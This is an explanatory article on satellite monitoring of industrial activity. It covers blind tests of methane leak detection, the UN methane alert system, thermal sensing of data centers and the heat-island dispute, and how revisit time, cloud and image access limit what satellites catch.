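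Estimates of the rate were somewhat less accurate than in 2021. Of these, 55 percent fell within 50 percent of the metered flow, and the worst was 456 percent too high. One team, from the satellite company Maxar, later found that it had misread an outdated library of reference spectra, which had probably inflated its estimates by a factor of 2.3. Without Maxar, the share within 50 percent of the metered flow rises to 63 percent. The teams were also too confident, as their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true flow only 70 percent of the time.

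Aircraft measurements have slightly smaller percentage errors than satellite measurements. In a related test of four airborne systems, 68 to 80 percent of estimates were within 50 percent of the true flow. The main advantage of aircraft is that they can detect leaks 10 to 1,000 times smaller than satellites can.

### Why the smallest detection is not a threshold

If a method detects a leak once, that shows only that it can happen. A probability-of-detection curve shows how often it happens at each emission rate. To draw one, researchers make many releases at many different rates, record each as detected or missed, and fit a curve through the results. A simple form is

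P(Q) = 1 / (1 + (Q₅₀ / Q)^s)

where P is the probability of detecting a leak of rate Q, Q₅₀ is the rate at which the method finds half of the leaks, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The detection rates that Paolo and colleagues gave for ships of different lengths are points on such a curve.

An imaginary satellite with Q₅₀ = 0.3 t/h and s = 2 detects 10 percent of leaks at 0.1 t/h, 50 percent at 0.3 t/h and 90 percent at 0.9 t/h. In 20 releases at 0.1 t/h, it has an 88 percent chance of at least one detection (1 − 0.9²⁰). Its owner could then announce that it has detected a leak of 0.1 t/h, although it misses nine out of ten leaks of that size. More releases would probably lower the record without any improvement in the satellite. Someone who needs to catch 90 percent of leaks should plan on a detection threshold of 0.9 t/h, nine times the advertised figure.

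Neither Arizona test produced enough data to draw such a curve for each satellite, so the table above gives record detections rather than detection thresholds. Sherwin and colleagues estimate that a curve would take on the order of 100 measurements per satellite, more than ten times what any satellite had in the 2021 test.

A curve is also valid only for particular conditions, including wind speed, because wind thins the plume. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) therefore divides the emission rate by the wind speed to describe which releases a new program can detect. A leak of 1 t/h in a 2 m/s wind is about as visible as a leak of 2.5 t/h in a 5 m/s wind. The program, which analyzes data from NASA's EMIT instrument on the International Space Station, found five of seven controlled releases. A sixth appeared on its map of excess methane, but the program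 gave it a probability below the researchers' threshold for a detection. With only seven releases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 96 percent.

Ground cover also makes a large difference. In its technical documentation, Orbio Earth defines a threshold as an emission rate that its model detects in a stated percentage of cases, and it tests the model with simulated plumes. In one example, averaged over a range of emission rates, the model found 73 percent of the plumes at Hassi, in the Algerian desert, and 44 percent in the Permian Basin, a dry oil region in Texas and New Mexico. It found 11 percent in the greener Marcellus region of the eastern United States. A threshold from an Arizona desert is therefore probably too low for Pennsylvania.

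The Arizona teams also knew where to look. Their maps of excess methane often showed other bright patches, along a highway and over a body of water, that were as strong as the real plume. An analyst who knows where the stack is can ignore these patches, but someone searching an unfamiliar region has to examine each one, for example by checking whether it follows a road or appears again on other days. Sherwin and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell whether anyone would find a leak of 0.033 t/h in the field.

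In the 2022 test, the teams gave 34 correct verdicts of "no methane" and no false positives, but this is limited evidence that a search would produce few false alarms. Zero errors in 34 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8 percent, and the uncertainty is larger than that because several teams judged the same images. The verdicts also all concerned a single known spot, whereas a search would involve thousands.

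A longer test in 2025 involved 12 satellite systems and 15 teams. Its releases ran throughout the year, which covered more seasons and gave the most active satellites many more attempts. But the teams still knew the site, and some used that knowledge in their methods. GHGSat's plume outlines usually began at the known source, and Carbon Mapper's program took distance from it into account. This test, too, was therefore a better measure of how well satellites monitor a known site than of how well they find leaks at unknown locations.

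### Wide coverage or a low threshold

Satellites that survey the whole planet for methane detect only the largest leaks. TROPOMI, on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, is an area mapper, designed to measure gas over whole regions. GHGSat and Tanager-1 are point-source imagers, which operators aim at particular places.

| | Pixel size | Strip width | Time between passes | Approximate detection limit |
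|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 5.5 × 7 km | 2,600 km | 1 day | 10 t/h |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | 290 km | 10 days per satellite | 1–5 t/h |
| GHGSat | 25 m | 12 km | 1–2 days with 16 satellites | 0.1–0.2 t/h |
| Tanager-1 | 30 m | About 20 km | About 7 days | 0.06–0.13 t/h |

*Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024) gives the coverage figures for TROPOMI, and the intervals for GHGSat and Tanager-1 apply to the 2025 test site. The instruments can be ranked only roughly by detection limit, because the limits come from different methods and most have no stated probability of detection. The limit for Tanager-1 is predicted for fairly bright ground and a wind of 3 m per second. Carbon Mapper, which analyzes the satellite's data, says that aircraft flights beneath the satellite and controlled releases have confirmed this limit, but those releases were not blind.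 None of the three tests included TROPOMI, because the equipment could not produce a leak large enough for it to detect.

TROPOMI's limit is so high mainly because its pixels dilute the gas. If a plume fits inside a single pixel of width W, its average excess there is

excess = Q / (U × W)

A methane leak of 1 t/h releases 0.28 kg per second. In a wind of 3 m per second, that adds at most 3.7 grams per square meter to a 25 m pixel, about a third of the roughly 11 grams of methane already in the air above each square meter. The increase is smaller once the plume is wider than 25 m, which happens soon after release. Over a pixel 6 km wide, the same leak adds 0.015 grams per square meter, or 0.14 percent, which ordinary variation in the measurements would hide.

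TROPOMI can show which region has too much methane, and a point-source imager can then find the facility. Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022), in *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions*, combined three sets of satellite data for the west coast of Turkmenistan, one of the world's largest methane hotspots. They found 29 sources that had emitted more than 1.8 t/h between 2017 and 2020. Older images showed that such emissions had occurred there for decades.

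How much a satellite misses at a given detection threshold depends on how the gas is divided among leaks. Sherwin and colleagues calculated this for the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin, where aircraft had detected 1,985 emissions. A satellite survey that caught everything above 5 t/h would find only 11 of them, but those 11 account for 19 percent of the gas. With a threshold of 1 t/h, it would find 117 emissions and 47 percent of the gas, and at 0.1 t/h it would find 1,182 emissions and 89 percent. A fairly insensitive satellite can therefore help efforts to limit climate change, but it is nearly useless for checking whether a particular operator has a leak.

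The calculation assumes that a survey finds every leak above the threshold and none below it. Real surveys would do worse, partly because many leaks are intermittent. Satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same part of the Earth, can watch continuously but detect only very large releases. *Coordinated satellite, aircraft, and ground-based observations of a large transient methane release* used geostationary satellites to follow the venting of a New Mexico gas pipeline, and the resulting estimates agreed with those from other satellites, an aircraft and instruments on a truck.

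The Environmental Defense Fund built MethaneSAT to measure methane across whole regions with high precision, but the satellite failed in June 2025, about a year after launch. By then GHGSat's fleet had grown to 16 satellites, and the builders of Tanager-1 were assembling three more Tanager satellites.

### Who answers an alert

Finding a leak does not stop it, so the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sends governments and companies free notifications of large plumes through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which began in 2023. MARS now uses data from more than 35 satellites. Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026) reported that the system had expanded beyond oil and gas to coal mines and landfills.

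Recipients ignore most of these alerts. In 2024, UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* reported a 1 percent response rate to more than 1,200 alerts. By October 2025, the rate had reached 12 percent, with over 3,500 alerts sent to 33 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025). The rate has risen little since. In June 2026, UNEP (2026) reported a rate of 13 percent and more than 5,000 alerts.

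A response means only that someone investigated the alert and sent information back to UNEP, not that anyone repaired the leak. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reported that MARS had confirmed reductions at 46 sources in 13 countries by November 2026. Dividing 46 by 5,000 would understate the repair rate, because one persistent leak can trigger many alerts and UNEP counts only the repairs it has verified.

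Response rates also vary widely between countries. By November, 13 countries were answering at least 80 percent of their alerts, and nine of those were answering all of them. The worldwide rate was still 13 percent in June, so many of the other countries must have been answering very few.

*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and UNEP, describes how to handle an alert. An official receives the alert and identifies the likely operator, though not always correctly. The operator then looks for the source and repairs it or plans a repair, and the official checks the work and reports back to UNEP. The guide suggests 30 days for the whole process in the most urgent cases and 90 days in the least urgent. It also recommends giving officials clear legal authority to make operators answer,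 because the alert system cannot compel anyone.

Operators can fix leaks much faster when they want to. In the Permian Basin, Carbon Mapper used Tanager-1 to find a pipeline leaking about 4.3 t/h and reported it on 9 October. The operator closed the leak by the next day, and a new image on 24 October confirmed the repair. In Algeria, a MARS alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades.

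## What heat measured from space says about a working plant

Most industrial sites do not leak methane, but nearly all of them give off heat. That heat is useful evidence because photographs are better at showing that a plant has been built than that it is running. Little changes outside a data center once construction ends. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity, and they show only that staff are probably on site. Heat can show that the equipment is on, but only if enough of it warms a surface visible to the satellite.

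### Taking a temperature from orbit

Every surface radiates, and a warmer surface radiates more. The power that one square meter gives off is

M = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but start at absolute zero. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. ε is the emissivity, the ratio of the surface's radiation to that of an ideal emitter at the same temperature. An ideal emitter gives off 459 watts per square meter at 300 K (27 °C) and 524 watts at 310 K. This radiation is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, in the thermal infrared.

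*A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes a tool that calculates ground temperature automatically from US Landsat satellite data. It converts the sensor's reading into radiance, the radiation arriving at the satellite. From that it calculates a brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would emit the same amount of radiation. It then corrects this to get the ground temperature.

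Correcting for emissivity is hard in industrial areas because the materials vary so much. Concrete, water and leaves mostly have emissivities above 0.9, while bare metal can be far below 0.5. For a roof at 300 K with an emissivity of 0.90, a program that assumes an emissivity of 1 will calculate a temperature of about 292 K, although sky radiation reflected by the roof makes the error somewhat smaller. An error of 0.01 in the emissivity shifts the result by about 0.75 K. *HeatMat* (2026), which compares a simulation of surface temperatures in Detroit with a Landsat image, puts Landsat's accuracy at about 3 K.

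The satellite measures the temperature of the surfaces facing it, which can differ a lot from the air temperature. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) criticizes the use of these measurements to judge how much heat people experience outdoors. The difference also matters for industrial monitoring, because air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use. Even if a fan blows out a lot of warm air, the satellite mostly measures the temperature of the fan, its casing and the roof.

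### Why a small source fades into its pixel

Heat from a source smaller than a pixel blends with that of its surroundings, as reflected light does in an optical image. For sources no more than a few tens of degrees warmer than their surroundings, a simple approximation works:

pixel warming ≈ share of the pixel that the source covers × the source's excess temperature

Suppose a data center has a 2,000-square-meter outdoor yard of fans and chillers that is 10 K warmer than its surroundings. A Landsat thermal pixel is about 100 m wide and covers 10,000 square meters, so the yard fills a fifth of it and raises its measured temperature by 2 K. VIIRS, an instrument on US weather satellites, has thermal pixels 375 m wide at its sharpest, and the same yard raises the measured temperature of one of those by only 0.14 K.

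Commercial satellites have smaller pixels. Hydrosat (2026) sells surface temperatures in 30 m pixels and claims an error of less than 2 K. SatVu, a British company, sells images with 3.5 m pixels from its HotSat satellites.

| Pixel width | Share of a pixel, or number of pixels, that the yard fills | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | About 160 pixels | 10 K in each |
| 30 m | About 2 pixels | Up to 10 K |
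| 100 m | 20 percent | 2 K |
| 375 m | 1.4 percent | 0.14 K |

The figures for 100 m and 375 m assume that the whole yard falls within one pixel. If it lay across the corner where four Landsat pixels meet, each would warm by about 0.5 K. Landsat's thermal data usually come in 30 m pixels, but these are interpolated from the coarser measurements and contain no extra detail.

At 3.5 m resolution, the yard covers 160 pixels, which may be enough for an analyst to see that one row of chillers is warm and the next is cold.

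### Flares and kilns

Flames are much easier to detect than the approximation predicts. Oil and gas sites burn unwanted gas in flares at around 1,800 K. A flame at that temperature radiates most strongly at about 1.6 micrometers, where ground at 300 K gives off almost nothing.

A flame with an area of 10 square meters fills about one part in 56,000 of a VIIRS pixel, which is 750 m wide at 1.6 micrometers. If the flame radiates like an ideal emitter, it still emits about a million times as much light at that wavelength as all the ground in the pixel. At night, no reflected sunlight hides it, so a satellite can detect a flame that fills only a tiny fraction of a pixel.

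VIIRS Nightfire, a data service from the Colorado School of Mines, monitors more than 20,000 hot sites every night. It calculates a source's temperature from the ratios between its brightness at several wavelengths, then uses the temperature and total brightness to calculate its area. The service keeps separate catalogs of gas flares and other heat sources. Its record for a liquefied natural gas plant in Freeport, Texas, covers 2012 to 2021, long enough to compare flaring from year to year.

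However, a flare is poor evidence of normal production, because plants also burn gas when something has gone wrong. HotSat-1, SatVu's first satellite, imaged Kuwait's Al Zour refinery after a fire had shut it down. According to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), the flare stack was still active two weeks later.

Cement works and steelworks keep their hottest material inside equipment, but the outside of that equipment can also be very hot. A cement kiln 60 m long and 4 m wide, with an outer shell at 550 K and surroundings at 300 K, would cover 2.4 percent of a Landsat pixel. Multiplying that share by the 250 K temperature difference gives an approximate warming of 6 K for the pixel. The exact calculation for Landsat's wavelength gives about 11 K, because radiation rises faster than temperature. A roof over the kiln would hide much of this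 warming. A data center that takes its power from the grid has no outdoor surface nearly as hot.

### Why the surroundings set the limit

Landsat's thermal sensor has random noise of about a tenth of a kelvin or less, so it should detect a warming of 2 K, but that warming can be hard to attribute to industry because neighboring surfaces often differ by several kelvins for other reasons. A dark roof heats up more in the sun than a pale one, and a lawn stays cooler than a parking lot because water evaporates from its plants. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) lists evaporation, shade and wind among the causes of such differences, and reports that cloud makes a pixel look colder than the ground beneath it.

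If ordinary pixels in an industrial district vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 K, about 16 percent of them will be at least 2 K warmer than average, and the cooling yard would look no different from these. In VIIRS pixels, where the yard adds 0.14 K, about 47 percent of ordinary pixels would be at least that much warmer than average. A less noisy sensor would hardly change either percentage.

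Averaging images from many dates reduces the effect of passing weather but not that of a dark roof, which is present in every image. Comparing a site with its own past removes such permanent differences, as long as the surface stays the same. This works for a finished plant that starts and stops, but much less well for a new one, because construction replaces fields with roofs and concrete shortly before the equipment starts to give off heat.

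Night images are better for finding waste heat because they avoid direct sunlight, but walls and paving still release the day's warmth for hours after sunset.

### Heat that leaves without warming the surface

A plant can also get rid of a lot of heat while its surfaces stay fairly cool. At 10 K above its surroundings, the 2,000-square-meter yard radiates only about 0.13 megawatts (MW) more than when it is switched off. If its machinery is removing 20 MW of heat from the data halls, the extra radiation carries away less than 1 percent of that heat, and moving air carries away nearly all the rest.

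The amount of heat that moving air carries depends on its flow as well as its temperature:

heat removed = mass of air per second × heat capacity of air × rise in the air's temperature

If the operator doubles the airflow, the air warms by only half as much while removing the same 20 MW of heat. The equipment in its path will probably be cooler too, even though the data center uses just as much electricity.

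Evaporation weakens the link further. Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so a cooling tower that evaporates roughly 8 liters a second removes 20 MW. The heat leaves in the vapor, and the wet surfaces can stay close to air temperature or even below it. A data center with cooling towers may therefore look much colder from above than one of equal power with dry, air-cooled chillers. IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) reported that David Smeulders, a professor of energy technology in Eindhoven, raised the choice of cooling method as a complication for satellite studies of data centers. Some sites also discharge warm water, which carries heat elsewhere.

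### The dispute over data center heat islands

In March 2026, researchers claimed that data centers warm the land so strongly that even coarse satellite data show it. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a 500 m grid from 2004 to 2024. They selected 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. For each one, they took the average temperature in the month when it opened and subtracted the average for the months before:

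Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

T₀ is the seasonally corrected temperature in the opening month, and k is the number of earlier months in the comparison. The average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual rises ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Changing the comparison period from one year to ten made little difference. The researchers also reported warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km.

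These figures are hard to reconcile with the size of the heat source. The cooling yard in the earlier example would warm a 500 m pixel by 0.08 K, so producing the average rise would take about 26 such yards in the same pixel. Judge (2026) points out in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of the data centers in the sample were fairly small, around 10 to 20 MW, and that operators power them up gradually. With a gradual start, waste heat should not cause an abrupt jump in the opening month. Judge, an analyst at the data center industry body Uptime Institute, argues that concrete roofs and parking lots could explain the warming without any waste heat.

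A rough energy calculation supports his objection. A circle 4.5 km in radius covers 64 square kilometers. Ground that is 1 K warmer radiates about 6 watts more per square meter, so keeping the whole circle 1 K warmer would take about 380 MW, even without counting the heat the ground loses to the air. A 20 MW data center gives off about a twentieth of that.

A later study in *Environmental Research Letters* tested the claim with 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centers near Tokyo, all built between 2011 and 2025. It compared operating data centers with control sites. Its publisher summarized the results in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026). By day, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after a data center opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced. At night, when waste heat should be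 easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Warming across the whole cluster was below 0.3 °C.

The researchers also checked sites in dry and continental climates, where the ground did become warmer at night. But the warming began during construction, before anyone had installed a server, and it resembled the warming around ordinary commercial buildings such as warehouses. This is strong evidence against waste heat as the main cause, because it separates the effect of the building from the effect of the computers. The researchers also calculated that the regional warming in the earlier claim would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centers could release.

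The Tokyo result has weaknesses. The lead author, Jiawei Jing, works for a development company, and the sample is small, with 12 sites in one region. *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an openly partisan HeadTopics article, identifies the satellite as Landsat and reports that the strongest analysis concerned a single data center with clearly separate construction and operating periods. If so, the daytime cooling may be more typical of that site's roof than of data centers in general.

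In contrast, Landsat images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data center from the first half of 2022 show the building visibly warmer than its surroundings. Either waste heat or the roof material could explain this, and a single image is not enough to tell which. The Tokyo study also suggests that a working data center may show no clear excess heat at Landsat's resolution.

The study does not rule out small hot spots. It estimates that exhaust can warm the air by less than 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated cooling vents in dry climates. Surfaces next to the machinery may be much warmer, and a sensor with 3.5 m pixels could measure them separately.

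### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 m resolution in December. Bitcoin mines are data centers that run specialized computers to earn cryptocurrency. SatVu claimed the image showed heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were active or dormant.

SatVu did not identify the site's owner. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that consumes 700 MW. If the image shows that mine, it is an easy test, because the mine is one of the largest in the United States and SatVu knew where it was.

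SatVu also described the image as showing "near-real-time activity", although it was about two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from HotSat-1, which operated from June to December 2023 according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*.

The claim that warm equipment reveals activity is plausible. Part of a transformer's heat comes from electrical resistance in its windings and rises with the square of the current, so the windings produce a quarter as much heat at half load as at full load. A cold transformer beside several warm ones is therefore probably idle or lightly loaded. But wind, air temperature and the transformer's own cooling fans also affect how warm it looks. HotSat-1 measured mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths than Landsat's thermal sensor. In daylight, its measurements include some reflected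 sunlight, which can make a pale surface look warmer than it is.

SatVu's newer satellite, HotSat-2, can show only warm patches on the roof and warm equipment outdoors. It cannot see inside buildings, although the headline in The National suggested it could. The article also called SatVu's cameras 30 times more powerful than those of NASA's Landsat. This roughly matches the ratio of their pixel widths, 100 m for Landsat and 3.5 m for SatVu, and is no evidence that HotSat measures temperature more accurately.

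### HotSat-2 and the problem of measuring load

HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* register listed it as operational on 1 July. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on 29 June. The satellite crosses the equator at about noon and midnight, so it can photograph a site when the sun is heating it most strongly and long after sunset.

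SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents its first images, all of large energy sites. One shows the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. This is a better test than Rockdale because an outside statement agrees with the image. As at Ajman, however, an early image does not show that anyone discovered the activity early. SatVu released the image on 7 May, after the announcement, so the public cannot tell whether its analysts had recognized the restart beforehand. The analysts also knew which refinery to watch.

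SatVu's other two examples are about how hard a plant was working. The company says that India's Jamnagar refinery was running below full capacity and that Gorgon, an Australian gas liquefaction plant, was at 50 percent when HotSat-2 imaged it at night. In the announcement, SatVu doesn't say how it estimated the 50 percent and gives no production figure to compare it with. An image may be enough to show whether a known plant is on or off, especially alongside earlier images of the same equipment, but estimating a percentage requires a tested relationship between surface temperature and output.

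For a data center, that relationship would link measured heat to electrical load. Analysts can estimate capacity from the cooling equipment, but that is different from the power in use on a given day. An independent test could be modeled on the methane releases in Arizona. An operator would meter a site's electricity use while a satellite imaged the site at different loads and in different seasons and weather. Analysts would then estimate the load without seeing the meter readings. SatVu's Rockdale announcement gives no temperatures or load figures, and Marinoni and colleagues compared temperatures with opening dates, not electricity use.

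## How often a place is seen, and what happens between images

Even an accurate estimate of a plant's load would describe only the moment the satellite passed overhead. A plant that looks idle at noon on Monday may have run all weekend. How soon anyone can look again depends first on the revisit time, the interval between consecutive opportunities to observe the same place.

### How an orbit sets the revisit time

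A satellite 700 to 800 km up circles the Earth in about 100 minutes, or roughly 14.4 times a day. Most imaging satellites fly nearly over the poles while the Earth turns beneath them, so each orbit crosses the equator about 2,800 km west of the previous one. Sentinel-2 records a strip 290 km wide, which leaves a gap of about 2,500 km between successive strips. The satellite fills that gap over the following days and then starts again.

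days between passes ≈ 40,075 × cos(latitude) / (14.4 × strip width × number of satellites)

The equator is 40,075 km long, and the strip width is also in kilometers. The formula includes the cosine of latitude because the orbits converge toward the poles and the strips overlap. The cosine falls from 1 at the equator to 0.5 at 60° north or south, so Helsinki gets about twice as many passes as Nairobi. The formula counts only daylight passes by a satellite that looks straight down. Radar and thermal sensors can also use the night half of each orbit.

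The formula gives a revisit interval of 9.6 days for one Sentinel-2 satellite at the equator. The real interval is 10 days because neighboring strips overlap slightly. A second satellite half an orbit away cuts it to five days. Al Jazeera's *التصعيد مع إيران يغير ملامح مطار بن غوريون* gives dates for three Sentinel-2 images of one Israeli airport that fit this schedule: 28 June, 8 July and 13 July 2026.

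| System | Satellites | Pixel size | Time between passes at the equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 2 | 100 m (thermal) | About 8 days |
| Sentinel-2 | 2 | 10 m | 5 days |
| Planet's daily coverage | More than 200 | About 3 m | About 1 day, over most land |
| WorldView-3 | 1 | Under 1 m | About 210 days looking straight down, or a few days if it tilts |

The Landsat and WorldView-3 figures come from the formula, using strip widths of 185 km for Landsat and 13 km for WorldView-3. The Planet figure comes from *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), which describes Planet's daily coverage of most of the Earth's land as unparalleled among commercial operators.

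A satellite that photographs a 13 km strip can revisit a site often only because it can tilt sideways. From an altitude of 600 km, a 30° tilt reaches places about 350 km to either side of its path. The satellite can therefore choose targets within a band 700 km wide, and it has a chance to photograph any given place about every four days. It still photographs only a 13 km strip on each pass, so it cannot cover a whole country that often.

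This distinction explains some impressive advertised figures. *EU explores possibility of creating its own network of reconnaissance satellites* (Kostina, 2025) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defense and space commissioner, said in March 2025 that the best commercial systems could update their data on military targets every 30 minutes. If daily coverage of the land is unparalleled, the 30-minute interval can only apply to a few places that a customer has picked.

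### From a pass to a usable image

Many opportunities to observe a place produce no usable image, often because of cloud. Satellites pass over high latitudes more often, but winter darkness offsets some of that advantage for optical cameras. At 60° north in late December, the noon sun is less than 7° above the horizon, and north of the Arctic Circle it does not rise for part of the winter.

Tilting the camera also makes the image less useful. At 30°, the satellite is about 15 percent farther from its target and sees the ground at a slant, so a 0.3 m pixel grows to roughly 0.35 by 0.4 m. Tall buildings hide whatever stands behind them. An analyst who needs to see the fans beside a data hall may have to reject an image that would be good enough for counting buildings.

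A sub-meter satellite generally photographs a place only if someone has ordered an image. This is called tasking, and customers compete for the satellite's time. CJR recounts that in October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available tasking on the only commercial satellite that could image Afghanistan at high resolution. The Mint opinion column *Why the Global South needs its own shared space architecture* claims that US military orders took up most such satellites during the Gulf conflict in March 2026, but gives no evidence.

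Delivery adds more time. Planet normally supplies images within hours of a pass, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). So does Copernicus, the EU program that runs the Sentinel satellites. Routine faults and repairs can cause further delays. In July 2026, ESA's *Unplanned Maintenance Activity on the Collaborative Data Access Service* (2026) warned users that images from the radar satellites Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D might arrive late.

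Cloud usually matters more than delivery. If a satellite passes every R days and a share c of its passes is clear, an observer who starts waiting at a random moment will wait on average

R/2 + R × (1 − c) / c

days for a clear image. With a five-day revisit and 40 percent clear passes, that is 2.5 + 7.5 = 10 days, twice the nominal interval. With daily passes and the same cloud, it is two days.

### The chance of catching an activity

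An activity may end before the clear image comes. The chance of catching it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − c × p)^k

where c is the chance that a pass gives a clear view, p is the probability of detecting the activity in a clear view, and k is the number of passes while the activity lasts. A single pass succeeds with probability c × p. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the pass fails, and raising the result to the power k gives the chance that every pass fails.

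Suppose that c is 0.4 and p is 0.9, so that one pass has a 36 percent chance of success. With a five-day revisit, the results are:

| How long the activity lasts | Passes during that time | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Usually none | 0.3 percent |
| 12 hours | Usually none | 4 percent |
| 5 days | 1 | 36 percent |
| 10 days | 2 | 59 percent |
| 30 days | 6 | 93 percent |
| 90 days | 18 | Over 99.9 percent |

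If an activity is shorter than the revisit time, the chance that a pass occurs during it is its duration divided by the revisit time. Twelve hours is a tenth of five days, so the chance of catching a 12-hour activity is 0.1 × 0.36, or about 4 percent.

Construction is therefore easy to detect. A site that takes a year to build gets 73 passes at this rate, and even if only one pass in ten is clear, the chance of at least one detection is about 99.9 percent. The changes also accumulate over months or years, and at large data centers they are often big enough to show in publicly available images, according to the Federation of American Scientists study.

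A ship-to-ship transfer of oil that takes 12 hours is much harder to catch. Radar works through cloud, but a radar satellite that passes every five days and detects 90 percent of the transfers in view will catch only 9 percent of all transfers. Methane venting that lasts an hour is harder still to catch, however sensitive the instrument. More frequent passes help a lot with such events. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, an investigative group, told CJR that the coverage and frequency of Planet's images allowed his team to track ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their broadcast positions.

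Some brief events leave traces that last longer. In May 2026, Reuters reporters used images from three kinds of Sentinel satellite to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers near Iran's Kharg Island. A slick may drift for days after a leak has stopped, and a demolished building remains visible until someone clears the rubble. For these events, the duration in the formula should be how long the trace lasts. Attribution is weaker, however, because the ship or aircraft responsible may have left before the image was taken.

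A trend can also reverse between images. At Ben Gurion Airport, Al Jazeera's analysts found the eastern parking areas crowded with aircraft on 28 June, emptier on 8 July and fuller again on 13 July. Someone with only the first and last images could have concluded that little had changed. On 14 July Israel's transport minister ordered a ban on further US refueling planes, and the airport authority lifted it the next morning. A satellite that passed on 13 July and next on 18 July would have taken no images during the ban.

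### When every pass fails for the same reason

The formula treats passes as independent, but weather persists. For example, a place might have 70 percent of passes clear in the dry half of the year and 10 percent in the wet half, which still averages 40 percent. The chance of catching a 30-day activity there would be 99.7 percent in the dry season but only 43 percent in the wet season. If the activity is equally likely to fall in either season, the average is about 71 percent, well below the 93 percent the formula gives with c = 0.4.

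With a single pass, the average chance of catching a five-day activity remains 36 percent even when cloud is persistent. Persistent cloud makes the formula optimistic only when the observer relies on repeated attempts, so it also limits the benefit of daily satellites. Five daily passes would in theory raise the chance from 36 to 89 percent, but one slow-moving storm could hide the site on all five.

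Missed detections can also persist from one pass to the next. Suppose the detection probability p is 0.9 because 90 percent of sites are plainly visible and a roof hides the other 10 percent. Six passes would then find 86 percent of the sites, rather than the 93 percent expected if misses were independent between passes, and no number of passes would find more than 90 percent.

Time of day creates a similar blind spot. Most optical satellites pass over each place at nearly the same local time, so that the light is comparable from one image to the next. Suppose a satellite always passes at 10:30, and a factory vents gas every day from 8:00 to 18:00. The factory vents 42 percent of the time, but every clear image will show a plume. An analyst who assumes that it vents around the clock will overstate its annual emissions by a factor of 2.4.

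If the same factory vents from 20:00 to 6:00 instead, no image will show its plume, and the analyst will estimate zero. Adding another satellite that also passes at 10:30 would double the number of images but leave both errors unchanged. A sensor that works in the dark and passes at a different hour would help more, as HotSat-2's midnight passes do for heat.

Activity that starts and stops at random causes less bias, but estimating how often it happens takes many images. If three of ten clear images show a flare burning, the best estimate is that it burns 30 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If a satellite passes every five days and 40 percent of passes are clear, collecting those ten images takes about four months.

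### Who can withhold images

An image can also exist without being available to the public. Since 1992, commercial satellite operators in the United States have needed a federal license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to CJR, these licenses include "shutter control", which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. A 2020 update to the law acknowledged that foreign satellites could supply much of the same data, and said any restriction should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

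The US government has never formally invoked shutter control, but it has other ways to limit commercial imagery, including its power as a large customer. *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, from EAMENA, a project that monitors threatened heritage sites, describes a separate amendment to US law that limited commercial images of Israel to a ground sample distance of 2 m, while images of the rest of the world reached 0.5 m. A cooling fan 2 m across would fill at most one pixel in a 2 m image.

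In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a service through which Ukrainian units had ordered free images from several US and European companies. *Ukraine loses access to satellite intelligence, but not completely* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) reported that they could still buy images. One military source gave a price of $350 for a black-and-white image of 25 by 25 km at 50 cm resolution, or about $0.56 per square kilometer. The minimum in the Federation of American Scientists study was $15. The lower price comes from one unnamed buyer, but if others could get it, imaging an area the size of Lebanon once would cost about $6,000 instead of $150,000. Ukraine could also order radar images from ICEYE, and within days the United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing.

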